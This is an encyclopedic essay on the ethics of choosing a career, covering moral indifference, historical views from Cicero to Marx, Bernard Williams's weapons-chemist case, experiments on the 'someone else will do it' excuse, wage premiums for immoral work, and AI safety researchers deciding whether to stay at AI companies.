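# The Ethics of Choosing a Career: Weighing Moral and Non-Moral Reasons

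## What it means to call a career choice morally indifferent

The ethics of career choice is a small branch of practical ethics concerned with how people should choose paid work, and how much moral considerations should count beside salary, interest, talent and family. Most people think a few careers are wrong, a few are saintly, and the rest are a matter of taste. Danaher (2020) describes a similar attitude in *Should I Become an Academic?*, where he says most of us assume that the choice is ethically neutral outside extreme cases such as the assassin, the torturer and the arms dealer. He adds that careers advisers often reinforce this assumption by asking about aptitudes and talents but not about the morality of the work.

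Danaher offers this as an observation, without figures, and there is some evidence against it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) cites a newspaper survey in which over 70 per cent of students said that ethical considerations were crucial in choosing an employer. Both may be right, because choosing an employer differs from choosing a line of work. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, calls the line of work a career and the particular post a job. Nobody thinks accounting is a wrong career, but keeping the books for the Mafia is a wrong job within it. A student can refuse to work for a firm with a bad reputation and still believe that the decision to train as an accountant was morally indifferent.

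A moral reason for or against a job is one that counts because of what the work does to other people or what the worker owes them. Pay, enjoyment, talent, status and location are non-moral reasons, but one fact can supply both kinds. A good salary is a non-moral reason to take a job if the worker will enjoy spending it, and also a moral reason if she owes support to an elderly parent.

### Four claims in one phrase

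Someone who calls an ordinary career morally indifferent may have any of these in mind:

- The career is permissible, meaning that it is not morally wrong to take it.
- Morality does not require anyone to take it.
- No moral reason bears on the choice, so morality does not rank the options.
- Moral reasons do bear on the choice, but other reasons outweigh them.

A career choice is morally indifferent in the strict sense only if no moral reason bears on it. This is the hardest of the four claims to establish, since a single difference in what two jobs do for other people refutes it. It also contradicts the claim that moral reasons are outweighed, because a reason must exist to be outweighed. In conversation, people shift from one claim to another without noticing. They ask whether it would be wrong to take the job, answer that it would not, and conclude that morality had nothing to do with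 the choice.

Suppose a newly qualified optician has offers from two shops with the same pay and hours. One is in a city street with four other opticians, and the other is in a country town that has none, where many people wear the wrong glasses or go without. She does nothing wrong if she takes the city job, and few people would say that she must take the country one. Yet she has a moral reason to take the country job, because people in the town would see better if she did. Both jobs are therefore permissible, but the choice between them is not morally indifferent. If the city shop paid twice as much, the extra money might well outweigh the townspeople's need, but that need would still count as a reason. The choice would be morally indifferent if, for example, both shops were in the same street and had the same customers and standard of work.

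The step from "permissible" to "indifferent" also appears in deontic logic, the study of how notions such as duty and permission relate to one another. The traditional scheme classes every act as obligatory, impermissible or optional. If O means "it is obligatory that", an act p is optional when ¬Op ∧ ¬O¬p, that is, when there is no duty to do it and no duty to leave it undone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), logicians and ethicists who named this formula almost always called it indifference. The entry treats this as a mistake, since attending a faculty meeting, for example, may be optional without being a matter of indifference.

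A colleague can sensibly advise, "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend." The standard system cannot express this advice without contradiction. If O stands for "ought" and p for "you attend", then "you can skip it" becomes ¬Op, and the whole sentence becomes Op ∧ ¬Op. Separating what one must do from what one ought to do solves the problem. It also allows for options that a person can take but ought not to, which the entry calls permissibly suboptimal. The optician's city job is one of these if the pay is equal and nothing else favors it. Paul McNamara's system for distinguishing such notions has twelve categories, where the old scheme had three.

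An act is supererogatory when it is morally better than the minimum morality permits but is not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern discussion to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". Urmson argued that when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save others, his act is not obligatory, indifferent or prohibited. Philosophers still disagree about which acts count as supererogatory. Some include small favours and courtesies, while the entry favours a narrower use that requires some sacrifice from the agent. The wider use is more helpful for careers. The everyday view has a place for the saint but none for an optician who picks the country town without much sacrifice, and many career decisions are more like hers than the soldier's.

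Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, whose 1966 proposal the same entry reports, call an act indifferent only if doing it and not doing it are both morally neutral. An act can therefore be neutral without being indifferent. Selling spectacles in the city may be neutral in itself, while turning the post down to go where opticians are scarce would be good. This distinction helps to explain why the everyday view sounds plausible, since people who describe ordinary careers as neutral are usually considering only the work and not the alternatives to it.

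### The difference one person makes

The strength of the optician's moral reason depends on what would happen in the town without her. She is replaceable to the degree that someone else would do the same work if she did not. The counterfactual difference she makes is what happens if she takes the job, minus what would have happened otherwise. If another optician would open there next month, she adds a month of eye tests and whatever she does better than the newcomer, but she adds ten years of tests if nobody else would come for that long. MacAskill gives this difference great weight because charity jobs attract many applicants, and the next applicant may do an admired job nearly as well.

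The best argument that a career choice is morally indifferent would be that workers are completely replaceable. If someone equally able stood ready to fill every post, it would make no difference to the people served who took which post. Few labour markets are like that. The argument would also leave some moral reasons in place. Some concern what a worker owes to others, such as keeping a promise or not taking part in a wrong, and these do not obviously weaken because a substitute is available.

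MacAskill also distinguishes three questions that the phrase "what I should do" tends to merge: what a person is obliged to do, what she has most reason to do when everything counts, and what she has most altruistic reason to do. The need for a great personal sacrifice may well defeat an obligation, but it doesn't change how the careers rank altruistically. That ranking also matters to people who reject utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. MacAskill argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one consideration among others. This seems right, since a theory that gave no weight to whether people can see would be odd. Cholbi denies that anyone must choose the most beneficial job but still finds it admirable to do so, which gives no support to the claim that the choice is morally indifferent. Whether moral reasons should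 prevail when they conflict with non-moral ones is a separate dispute.

### From Cicero to Marx

Philosophers and preachers argued about the choice of an occupation long before anyone drew these distinctions, and the best known of them did not consider it morally indifferent. Cicero discussed it in 44 BC in the first book of *De Officiis*, a treatise on duties addressed to his son. He held that each person has four roles: the rational nature that all human beings share, an individual temperament, a position determined by chance, and a part that one chooses, such as philosophy, law or oratory. He considered this choice the hardest deliberation of all, and observed that people face it in early youth, when their judgement is weakest, and that most copy their parents or follow the crowd. He recalled the story of Hercules, who deliberated alone between the paths of Pleasure and Virtue, and remarked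 that ordinary people get no such opportunity.

Cicero advises people to follow their own bent, provided it is not a vicious one, even when other pursuits are weightier and better, just as actors choose the plays that suit them over the finest plays. He still treats the choice as an ethical one, because he thinks living in a way that fits one's nature is a matter of propriety, and propriety belongs to virtue. A person who chooses badly has therefore made an ethical mistake and should change course, gradually if circumstances do not allow a clean break.

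Catholic teaching added a ranking by distinguishing precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, such as poverty, chastity and obedience, which a few may follow in pursuit of perfection. An ordinary Christian life was blameless, but a monk's life was better. People commonly distinguish ordinary careers from saintly ones in much the same way.

Luther attacked that ranking, and Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) traces how Luther's view of work changed. At first he regarded worldly work as morally neutral, like eating and drinking. Later he held that a person could live acceptably to God only by fulfilling the duties of a worldly position, and he came to see the monastery as a selfish escape from them. This idea of the calling made every legitimate occupation equal in God's sight, which resembles the modern view that no honest trade is morally better than another.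 But it also made daily work a moral duty rather than a matter of indifference, and it left people little choice of occupation, since Luther increasingly taught that they should remain in the station where God had placed them.

In his early seventeenth-century *A Treatise of the Vocations*, the English Puritan Perkins defines a calling as a kind of life "ordained and imposed on man by God, for the common good". On his account, God assigns people to callings as a general posts soldiers. Perkins uses the common good as a test, so anyone who works wholly for himself abuses his calling, and people who live by usury, dice or gaming houses have no calling at all. He calls the proverb "Every man for himself, and God for us all" wicked. Perkins agrees with the everyday view that some occupations are wrong, but he also asks of every occupation whom it serves.

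*The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), offers more help to a defender of indifference. Kant calls a person "fantastically virtuous" if he admits nothing to be morally indifferent and strews his path with duties as if with traps. Such a person makes a moral question even of choosing between fish and meat, or beer and wine, when either would agree with him. Kant warns that virtue would become a tyranny if ethics adopted this attitude.

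Kant's point is hard to dispute when applied to dinner, but his diner's choice affects nobody else, whereas an occupation affects patients, customers or pupils for decades. The passage supports the view that some choices are morally indifferent, but it would take another argument to show that career choices are among them. Moreover, the tyranny Kant fears comes from duties, and one can deny that there is a duty at every step while accepting that there are moral reasons at many of them. Kant himself did not treat the use of one's abilities as a matter of taste. Danaher quotes another passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* in which Kant makes it a duty not to let one's talents rust.

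Marx's *Reflections of a Young Man on The Choice of a Profession* (1925) is a school-leaving essay he wrote in August 1835, aged seventeen. Marx writes that the chief guide in choosing a profession is "the welfare of mankind and our own perfection". He denies that the two can conflict, because he thinks people by nature perfect themselves only by working for the good of others. He appeals to history, in which the men considered greatest are those who worked for the common good, and to experience, in which the man considered happiest is the one who has made the most people happy. He also rules out professions that demand acts that are, or even appear to be, reprehensible, and warns that people who enter a profession without the talent for it will end up despising themselves.

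MacAskill cautions that the essay is not evidence of Marx's mature thought. Its weak point is that Marx gives little reason to believe the welfare of others and one's own fulfilment are in harmony. If they always pointed to the same profession, there would be nothing to weigh, and a person torn between a useful job and an absorbing one would have misunderstood her situation.

### A neglected question, and who faces it

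Academic philosophers later dropped the subject. In a paper published in 2014, MacAskill found that they had done very little work on it, although a career typically takes up more than 80,000 hours. The few who had written on it mostly asked whether a person may choose a non-altruistic career, whereas MacAskill asked which altruistic careers are better than others.

In *Democracy and Moral Development*, Norton (1990) attributes this neglect to the question from which modern moral philosophers begin. Since Hobbes, he argues, they have started by asking what is right to do in given moral situations, and so have treated many ordinary choices, including those of vocation, friends and books, as outside morality. Greek philosophers started by asking what a good life is, which brings every part of a life within ethics. Norton grants that this broad contrast has exceptions on both sides. It also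 rests on a wider use of "moral". For Norton, a vocation matters morally because it shapes the character of the person who takes it up, even if the work affects nobody else. Someone who limits moral reasons to what we do to others and owe them can accept all that he says about character and count it as a non-moral consideration, alongside fulfilment.

Not everyone has a choice of careers. MacAskill thinks that almost everyone in rich countries, and certainly anyone with a university education, can decide how to earn a living, and he expects the number worldwide to grow. If he means a free choice among careers, that estimate is generous. Cicero thought very few people had both outstanding gifts or learning and the leisure to deliberate. The young Marx observed that our relations in society begin to form before we can determine them, and that poor health rules out some professions. Someone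 with one offer and rent due can choose only between that job and no job, so reasons for preferring one post to another don't apply.

Choice can also narrow after a career begins. Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Perlman that most lawyers in large firms have little say over their cases and clients, so their most important ethical decision is whether to become lawyers at all. If Perlman is right, the question matters most for people who have several offers and have not yet committed to a career. Cholbi also thinks that people with many professional opportunities probably have to do more good through their work than people with few.

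## The chemist offered a job in weapons research

In *Against Utilitarianism*, from a 1973 book he published with J. J. C. Smart, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just taken his doctorate and is struggling to find work. Poor health limits the jobs George can do. His wife has to work, they have small children, and the strain is harming the family, especially the children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

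George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it himself, but that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. If George turns down the post, it will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder than George would.

Few people would call this choice morally indifferent, since there are moral reasons both for and against taking the job. George objects to the weapons, but he has a duty to support his children, and by accepting he could keep out a man more eager to do the research. Philosophers disagree about whether the other man's availability decides what George should do.

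### The utilitarian calculation

A utilitarian compares what will happen if George accepts with what will happen if he refuses:

1. The laboratory will fill the post either way, so a refusal does not reduce the number of chemists who work on weapons.
2. The rival would work with more zeal, so the research will advance faster if George refuses.
3. The salary would relieve George's wife and children.
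4. George would hate the work, and his unhappiness counts, but it is one man's unhappiness against the harm that faster weapons research could do.
5. George should therefore take the job.

Let R be the harm that the rival's research would do, G the harm that George's would do, F the gain to George's family and D George's distress. On this reasoning he should accept if

(R − G) + F > D.

The harm George would do counts only relative to the harm the rival would do, so R − G stays positive however terrible George's weapons are, as long as the rival's would be worse. The calculation also leaves out what the rival does next. If he works just as zealously at another weapons laboratory, R − G may fall to zero. Any salary the rival loses also offsets some of the gain to George's family. Williams does not say what happens to the rival, but a real person in George's position would need to find out.

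Williams considers whether utilitarians could avoid this conclusion by counting more remote effects, and decides that they could not. Suppose George takes the job and feels so guilty that his life and relationships suffer. If taking the job had the better consequences before his guilt was counted, then by utilitarian standards he has done nothing wrong, and his guilt is irrational. Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian should give such feelings little weight, and perhaps none. To show the danger of counting them, he imagines a society in which a prejudiced majority finds a harmless minority very disagreeable. If the majority's discomfort counts, removing the minority may have the better consequences overall. Williams also does not think that George would set a bad precedent, because his decision is not public enough and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about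 weapons work.

### What Williams objected to

Williams objects to how the utilitarian reaches the answer. On the utilitarian view, a person is as responsible for harm he fails to prevent as for harm he does himself, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. If George turns down the job, the rival's extra weapons count against George just as if he had made them. Williams thought this leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), the distinction that mattered to Williams was between my agency and other people's, and he was not much impressed by the traditional distinctions between doing and allowing harm, or between intending and foreseeing it.

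Williams connected this with integrity, by which he meant wholeness rather than honesty. People have projects, such as raising a family, serving a political cause or opposing cruelty, and their actions are their own because they come from these projects. One of George's projects is opposing chemical warfare. Utilitarianism requires him to treat it as one satisfaction among many and to give it up whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Here it would, largely because another man is enthusiastic about weapons. Williams called such a demand absurd and "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

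He paired George's case with that of Jim, a traveller who arrives in a small South American town where a captain is about to kill twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, all twenty will die. The captives and the other villagers beg him to accept.

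Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right about Jim, and objected only to treating the answer as obvious. He did not concede this about George, and thought many people would doubt that taking the job could be right. He also took seriously George's statement that he *cannot* accept. In later work he described a moral incapacity of this kind as something rewards could not overcome, though some forms of coercion could, so a higher salary would not move George but a threat to his family might.

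Williams offered no rule that yields both verdicts, but the cases differ in ways that matter for careers. Jim would perform a single act within the captain's plan, and nineteen people would live because of it. George would have to do weapons research every day, perhaps for years, and the benefit would be that the research probably went more slowly. The job might also change him. He would hear his colleagues' arguments for the weapons, he could hardly campaign against them, and his income would depend on developing them. After ten years he might be pushing the research as hard as the rival would have done, and the utilitarian case for taking the job would no longer hold.

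### Rival readings and utilitarian replies

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had taught Williams at Oxford, took the cases of George and Jim as intended to show that utilitarianism is false because it gives the wrong answer in both. Williams cannot have meant this, since he agreed with the utilitarian about Jim. He later wrote that if the stories had a resonance, it was not "the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition".

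Elizabeth Ashford read Bernard Williams as objecting that utilitarianism is too demanding because it requires people to set aside commitments that define who they are. She replied that any plausible morality requires this in emergencies, and that emergencies are common in a world with such extremes of wealth and poverty. If she read the objection correctly, it does little to justify George, the chemist, in refusing the job. If morality can require people to set aside a cherished project to save lives, it can require the same of him, provided that taking the job really would save lives.

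The objection is harder to answer as a claim about psychology. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of course notes, puts it simply: if you thought your commitments no more important than anyone else's, you would not really have any. A utilitarian must also see every project as something to give up if the total requires it. The argument then runs as follows:

- Nobody can be committed to a project while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
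- Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards all projects impartially and as dispensable.
- So nobody who accepts utilitarianism can have commitments.

Edward Harcourt and Tim Mulgan have read Williams in similar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and takes him to hold that utilitarianism leaves out agency altogether, because a decision always belongs to some particular person. This seems overstated, since people ask "How would you like it?" every day without ceasing to be themselves. The entry replies on Williams's behalf that everyday impartiality is only one ethical idea among many, whereas utilitarians judge all the others by impartiality.

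Utilitarians can reply that they already count commitments. Dropping one is painful because it is part of a person's sense of who he is. George's opposition to chemical weapons will also affect how he votes, what he marches for and what he says to friends for decades. If those effects are good, the job must do even more good for utilitarians to favour it. And if George cannot bring himself to accept, then accepting is not one of his options, and utilitarians only rank options. On this account, George may refuse in many more circumstances than Williams's version of the calculation suggests. Williams had anticipated the point about pain, and thought the argument was over once a man was prepared to count his deepest convictions as a source of disutility.

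Other utilitarians distinguish what makes an action right from how people should think. Perhaps people with firm commitments do more good than people who are always calculating, in which case people should have commitments on utilitarian grounds. Williams replied that a theory is redundant if it implies that nobody should think in its terms. Another problem is that one more person giving up their commitments might do good, even if the world would be much worse if everyone did. In an example of Fred Feldman's, a child falls through thin ice while several adults stand around the pond. One adult should go out to the child if the others will not, even though they would all drown if everyone went.

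A bolder reply accepts that utilitarians cannot have commitments in Williams's sense and denies that this is a loss. Our projects depend on other people's, so someone who will never consider giving one up for others' sake may damage both the project and the relationships that sustain it. This reply has some merit, because the rival may be wholeheartedly devoted to weapons research, and if so he has as much integrity, in Williams's sense, as George has. Having integrity does not show that either man's project deserves such loyalty. Williams is more persuasive on the narrower point that in choosing a job, George also chooses the purpose of his own working life. A calculation that treats him as a means of slowing down the rival leaves this out.

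### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A common excuse for taking a job like George's is that it makes no difference, because someone else would do the same work. The older chemist goes further and claims that George would do less harm than his replacement. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, give a political example. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because, he argued, other Western countries would quickly step in, with fewer scruples.

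Both forms rest on a factual claim that may be false. Schultz, in *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, a 2025 essay, thinks it usually is. When fewer people are willing to do a job, the employer has to raise the wage until someone accepts or the work is no longer worth paying for, so each refusal makes the activity a little more expensive. Some evidence suggests that work people regard as immoral does pay a premium. But Schultz moves rather quickly from what would happen if nobody took the job to what happens if one person turns it down. One refusal among several hundred applicants will hardly affect the wage, while a refusal by one of the three people with the right skills might delay a project for a year. Real applicants have to estimate the effect of refusing, which Williams stipulates in George's case.

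Even if someone else would take the job, that fact concerns only the consequences of refusing it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron, went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. Falk and colleagues quote his later remark that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had objected, but that this was no excuse. He compared it to saying that murder is acceptable because someone else would have committed it. A hired killer is still a murderer even if the client could easily have replaced him and the victim would have died anyway. Likewise, a chemist who takes a replaceable post in a weapons laboratory has still helped to make the weapons.

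The refined form of the excuse can sometimes justify taking part, because it includes a benefit to weigh against the wrong. Williams accepted something like this in Jim's case, and MacAskill relies partly on replacement when he defends people who take controversial jobs to donate. Someone who uses the plain form says only that the harm will happen anyway, and so has given no reason besides the pay to be the person who does it.

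### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have measured how strongly this thought affects behaviour. In their main experiment, Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first watched a video that showed how the mice would die. One set of subjects decided alone, each about one mouse. The rest decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every group had at least one taker, so all of its mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died anyway, which the subjects learned only afterwards.)

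The researchers explain the difference with a simple model of someone who cares about consequences. Let *p* be the chance, in the subject's own estimate, that his choice decides whether the mice live. Let *c* be the moral cost to him of their deaths, on a scale where €10 is worth 1. If he takes the money, he gets 1 − *c*. If he refuses, he can expect −(1 − *p*)*c*, since the mice may die regardless. Taking the money is at least as good for him when

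1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

A subject who is certain that his choice is decisive takes the money only if €10 matters at least as much to him as preventing the deaths. A subject who thinks his choice has a one in ten chance of being decisive will take it even if preventing the deaths matters ten times as much to him as the money. Consistent with this, people in groups took the money more often the less decisive they believed they were. The researchers estimated that 13.6 per cent would refuse it whatever they believed about the others.

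They found the same effect when the choice was between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. In that experiment, selfish choices in groups became more common when subjects repeated it. When group members decided one after another, almost nobody donated after learning that an earlier member had taken the money.

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman studied the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. Two of the markets limited how much each trader could trade, so anyone who held back reduced the total harm. In the unrestricted market, a single trader could take over all the trades that others declined.

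| Market | Most units one trader could trade | Units traded, as a share of what purely selfish traders would trade |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit | 1 of 5 | 75.5% |
| Restricted multi-unit | 3 of 15 | 78.3% |
| Unrestricted multi-unit | 15 of 15 | 99% |

The last trades left the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. In the unrestricted market, 83 per cent of participants tried to make such trades, but only 9 per cent of the same people would cancel a donation for €0.20 when deciding alone. When the researchers filled unrestricted markets with people moderately concerned about the charity, those people still traded 99.8 per cent of the units, so a few callous traders were not responsible for the result.

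To change what traders believed about one another, Ziegler and colleagues also told some of them about an earlier session in which many people had stayed active, and others about a session in which nobody had. Among those due to make the first offers, about 70 per cent of those told about the active session went on trading, compared with 44 per cent of the others. After the experiment, participants from all three markets rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate at best, so the traders in the unrestricted market had broken a norm they still recognised.

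Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a milder conclusion. Their experiments are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect of the excuse. The 2017 working paper reported a stronger result, that people used the excuse only where no norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The two results may be compatible, since "somewhat inappropriate" is a fairly weak judgment and a fast market in which others keep trading could weaken it.

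*Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft by Danzer and Holzmann (2025), tested the excuse by simply stating it, using a sample of 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train journey with lower emissions, and for some the choice led to a real payment or a donation to carbon reduction. Telling people that someone else might take their seat on the plane raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points, and telling them that the seat might stay empty raised it by 12.1 points. Both statements encouraged people to fly, although they make opposite predictions about what other travellers will do. This suggests that the excuse sometimes gives people permission to do what they already wanted, whether or not they have worked out the consequences.

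These experiments involved quick decisions about small sums, whereas a career lasts for decades in full view of family and colleagues, so we cannot infer from the percentages how many chemists would take George's post. The experiments do expose a weakness in the excuse, because the claim that "someone else will" may be true only because everybody believes it. George's rival wants the job for its own sake, so George's refusal would not discourage him. But if the other candidates are reluctant and are telling themselves the same thing, an open refusal could lead some of them to refuse as well, and the simple calculation would underestimate the effect of refusing.

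### Legal jobs that are wrong in themselves

If replacement does not excuse a wrong, it matters which jobs are wrong to begin with. Cholbi's example of keeping the books for the Mafia shows that a job can be wrong because of the enterprise it serves, even when the tasks are the same as in any accountant's office. The Mafia is a criminal organisation, however, and Schultz asks the harder question of which *legal* jobs nobody should take. He looks for entire types of job rather than particular posts, and proposes three criteria:

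- The job harms people, directly or indirectly.
- It requires intentional deception.
- It plays a key role in a morally troubling industry.

Schultz defines harm as anything that foreseeably risks lowering quality of life. He excludes selling cigarettes or fast food to customers who understand the risks. He thinks a job that meets all three criteria is clearly one to avoid. His possible examples include payday loan officers, programmers of video slot machines and people who market to children.

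George's job meets two of the criteria. The research is meant to produce weapons that injure people, and a research chemist, unlike a receptionist at the same laboratory, plays a key role in making them. But the work need not involve deception, so Schultz's combined test does not rule it out. He would probably not think this makes the job acceptable, since he offers the test as a cautious way to identify the worst cases, and he contrasts engineers who design landmines with those who design medical scanners.

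The gap suggests that deception also matters because deceived customers cannot give informed consent to a risk. The victims of a chemical weapon have not consented either, even though nobody has to lie to them. A better test would rule out a job if doing it well means knowingly making a substantial contribution to serious harm without the victims' consent or a strong enough justification. This test would allow research on gas masks or antidotes. Weapons for defence against an invader would need a separate argument about whether the harm is justified.

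The older chemist's proposal is also odd in light of the words "does the job well", because George would do good by being a less effective researcher than someone else his employer could have hired. If he works slowly on purpose, he deceives the people who pay him, but if he works as hard as he can, the older chemist loses much of his reason for wanting him hired.

Schultz warns against assuming that legal work must be acceptable, since legislators make mistakes and react slowly. For example, states could lawfully develop chemical weapons when Williams was writing, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 later prohibited it. Schultz is also not persuaded by people who say they need the job, because an assassin could say the same and he thinks few people have only unethical work open to them. George may be one of the few. His need makes it easier to forgive him for accepting, but the weapons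 would be just as harmful.

### Safety researchers at AI companies

Some researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe face a similar choice about working for the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he decided to leave the industry.

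Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. If so, conscientious staff have limited influence. In October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged researchers who put safety first to leave these companies. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to to keep doing work he loved, and George faces the same danger.

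Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some key staff who publicly endorsed Coxon's warning stayed at Anthropic. The case for staying resembles the older chemist's. If worried researchers leave, less worried ones may replace them, and the companies will build the systems anyway. A safety researcher can also do more than George, who could only slow the work down. She may find a dangerous fault before a model is released, or persuade managers to delay the release.

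This argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon's research helped advance the technology he feared, so he could justify staying only if his replacement would do more harm or if he could change the company's course. Benton worked on safety and is moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, so his question was where such work does the most good. Schultz accepts "I want to change things from the inside" only from people with a realistic chance of doing so, and thinks they must leave once they find they cannot. A researcher who stays for this reason should therefore be able to name a decision she could influence and say what would convince her that she had failed.

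## The copywriter offered a cigarette account

Williams thought that no salary would persuade George to do weapons research. Most people's objections to a job are weaker, and enough pay would overcome them. For *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell University students how much more a job writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes would have to pay for them to choose it over one writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society. A copywriter does much the same work for either client, so the extra pay is a rough measure of how much the student minds helping to sell cigarettes.

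### How an objection becomes a wage

A person's reservation wage for a job is the lowest wage at which she would accept it. Frank was therefore asking for the difference between two reservation wages. Suppose that five copywriters can all find work with the charity at $40,000 a year, and that they differ only in how they feel about cigarettes:

| Copywriter | Lowest salary from the charity | Lowest salary from the cigarette brand |
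|---|---|---|
| Ana | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Ben | $40,000 | $43,000 |
| Carla | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Dev | $40,000 | $65,000 |
| Eve | $40,000 | Would refuse any salary |

If the cigarette company needs three copywriters and pays them all the same, it has to offer $50,000, because Carla won't come for less. Dev and Eve stay with the charity even at that salary. Economists call the extra $10,000 a compensating wage differential, which is additional pay for a drawback that an otherwise similar job lacks. Ana gets it even though she has no objection to cigarettes.

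With two posts to fill, the company could pay $43,000, and with only one it would pay no premium, even though Eve would still refuse any salary. The premium depends on the most reluctant person the company has to hire, so it does not measure copywriters' average opinion of cigarettes, let alone the harm cigarettes do.

Adam Smith reasoned this way in 1776 about actors, opera singers and dancers, whose professions were then disreputable. He thought their very high pay was partly due to this bad reputation, and predicted that their pay would fall quickly if public opinion changed, because more people would apply.

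Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put the idea into a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

*w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*,

where *w* is the wage, *c* the effort the job takes, *I* how immoral people think the job is, *θ* how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* the value of her best alternative. Her reservation wage is therefore *u* + *c* + *θI*. Ana's *θ* is zero and Dev's is high. Two predictions follow: jobs with a bad reputation will pay more, provided that enough workers mind, and the people who take them will be those who mind least.

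### Pay in Swiss industries

To test the prediction about pay, the researchers compared the reputations of Swiss industries with their wages. They began with six industries they expected people to disapprove of: gambling, banking, lending, weapons manufacturing, tobacco manufacturing, and tobacco wholesaling. They added 14 others and asked 177 students to rate all 20 on a scale from very moral to very immoral. Since they might unconsciously have picked industries that suited their hypothesis, they also asked research assistants who did not know the research question to choose 50 industries. Forty-five students rated this second list, and so did 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland.

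The wage data came from a national survey of workers between 2010 and 2016. On the researchers' own list, an industry one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid 14.8 per cent more per hour. On the assistants' list, the figure was 7.4 per cent with the students' ratings and 9.1 per cent with the public's. For someone earning 40 francs an hour, that is about 3 to 6 francs more. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the largest runs from 6.7 to 22.9 per cent.

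These comparisons allow for differences in age, gender, nationality, experience, working hours, managerial duties, location, and industry size and sales, but they cannot rule out other explanations for the higher pay. Banks may pay well because they are unusually profitable, or because they hire people who could earn a lot anywhere, and a job in a weapons factory may be unpleasant for reasons unrelated to weapons. The American Economic Association's *Smoking bans and compensating differentials* (2022) notes that economists have had trouble finding direct evidence that employers pay compensation even for ordinary drawbacks such as inflexible hours. The Swiss figures also do not show whether the people in disreputable industries mind the work less than other people would.

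Earlier American studies face the same difficulty. Besides his survey, Frank analysed the salaries of recent Cornell graduates. Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006) report in *The price of morals* that he found moral satisfaction explained differences in pay better than qualifications or gender did. They doubted that new graduates had had time to weigh salary against conscience, so they applied his method to 440 business economists, most of them well into their careers. Those in profit-making sectors earned $105,475 on average, 38 per cent more than the $76,515 earned by those in universities, government and other non-profit work. Adjusting for qualifications and for the kinds of people who choose each sector increased the gap to almost 150 per cent. An estimate that changes so much with the statistical method is a poor guide to how much pay people give up for morally satisfying work. The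 students who rated the sectors for moral satisfaction also placed shops and factories below banks and securities firms, so they were probably not thinking mainly about harm.

### An experiment with malaria treatments

In the laboratory, Schneider and colleagues could change the morality of a job while keeping everything else about it the same. They recruited 240 people in Zurich, who competed in groups of six for work from computerised employers over 15 rounds. The job was to advise a client who had to choose one of ten options without knowing what each would do. Nine earned the client a franc and paid for one child's malaria treatment through UNICEF. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away.

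In some markets the adviser had to recommend one of the nine good options. In others she had to recommend the harmful one and state in writing that it would save the most children. Clients followed the advice 84 per cent of the time.

Beforehand, every participant had played a game in which lying about a die roll earned them more money but could cost another player and UNICEF money. The researchers classed the 27.5 per cent who lied for gain as having low moral concern. Nearly all the others had told the truth throughout.

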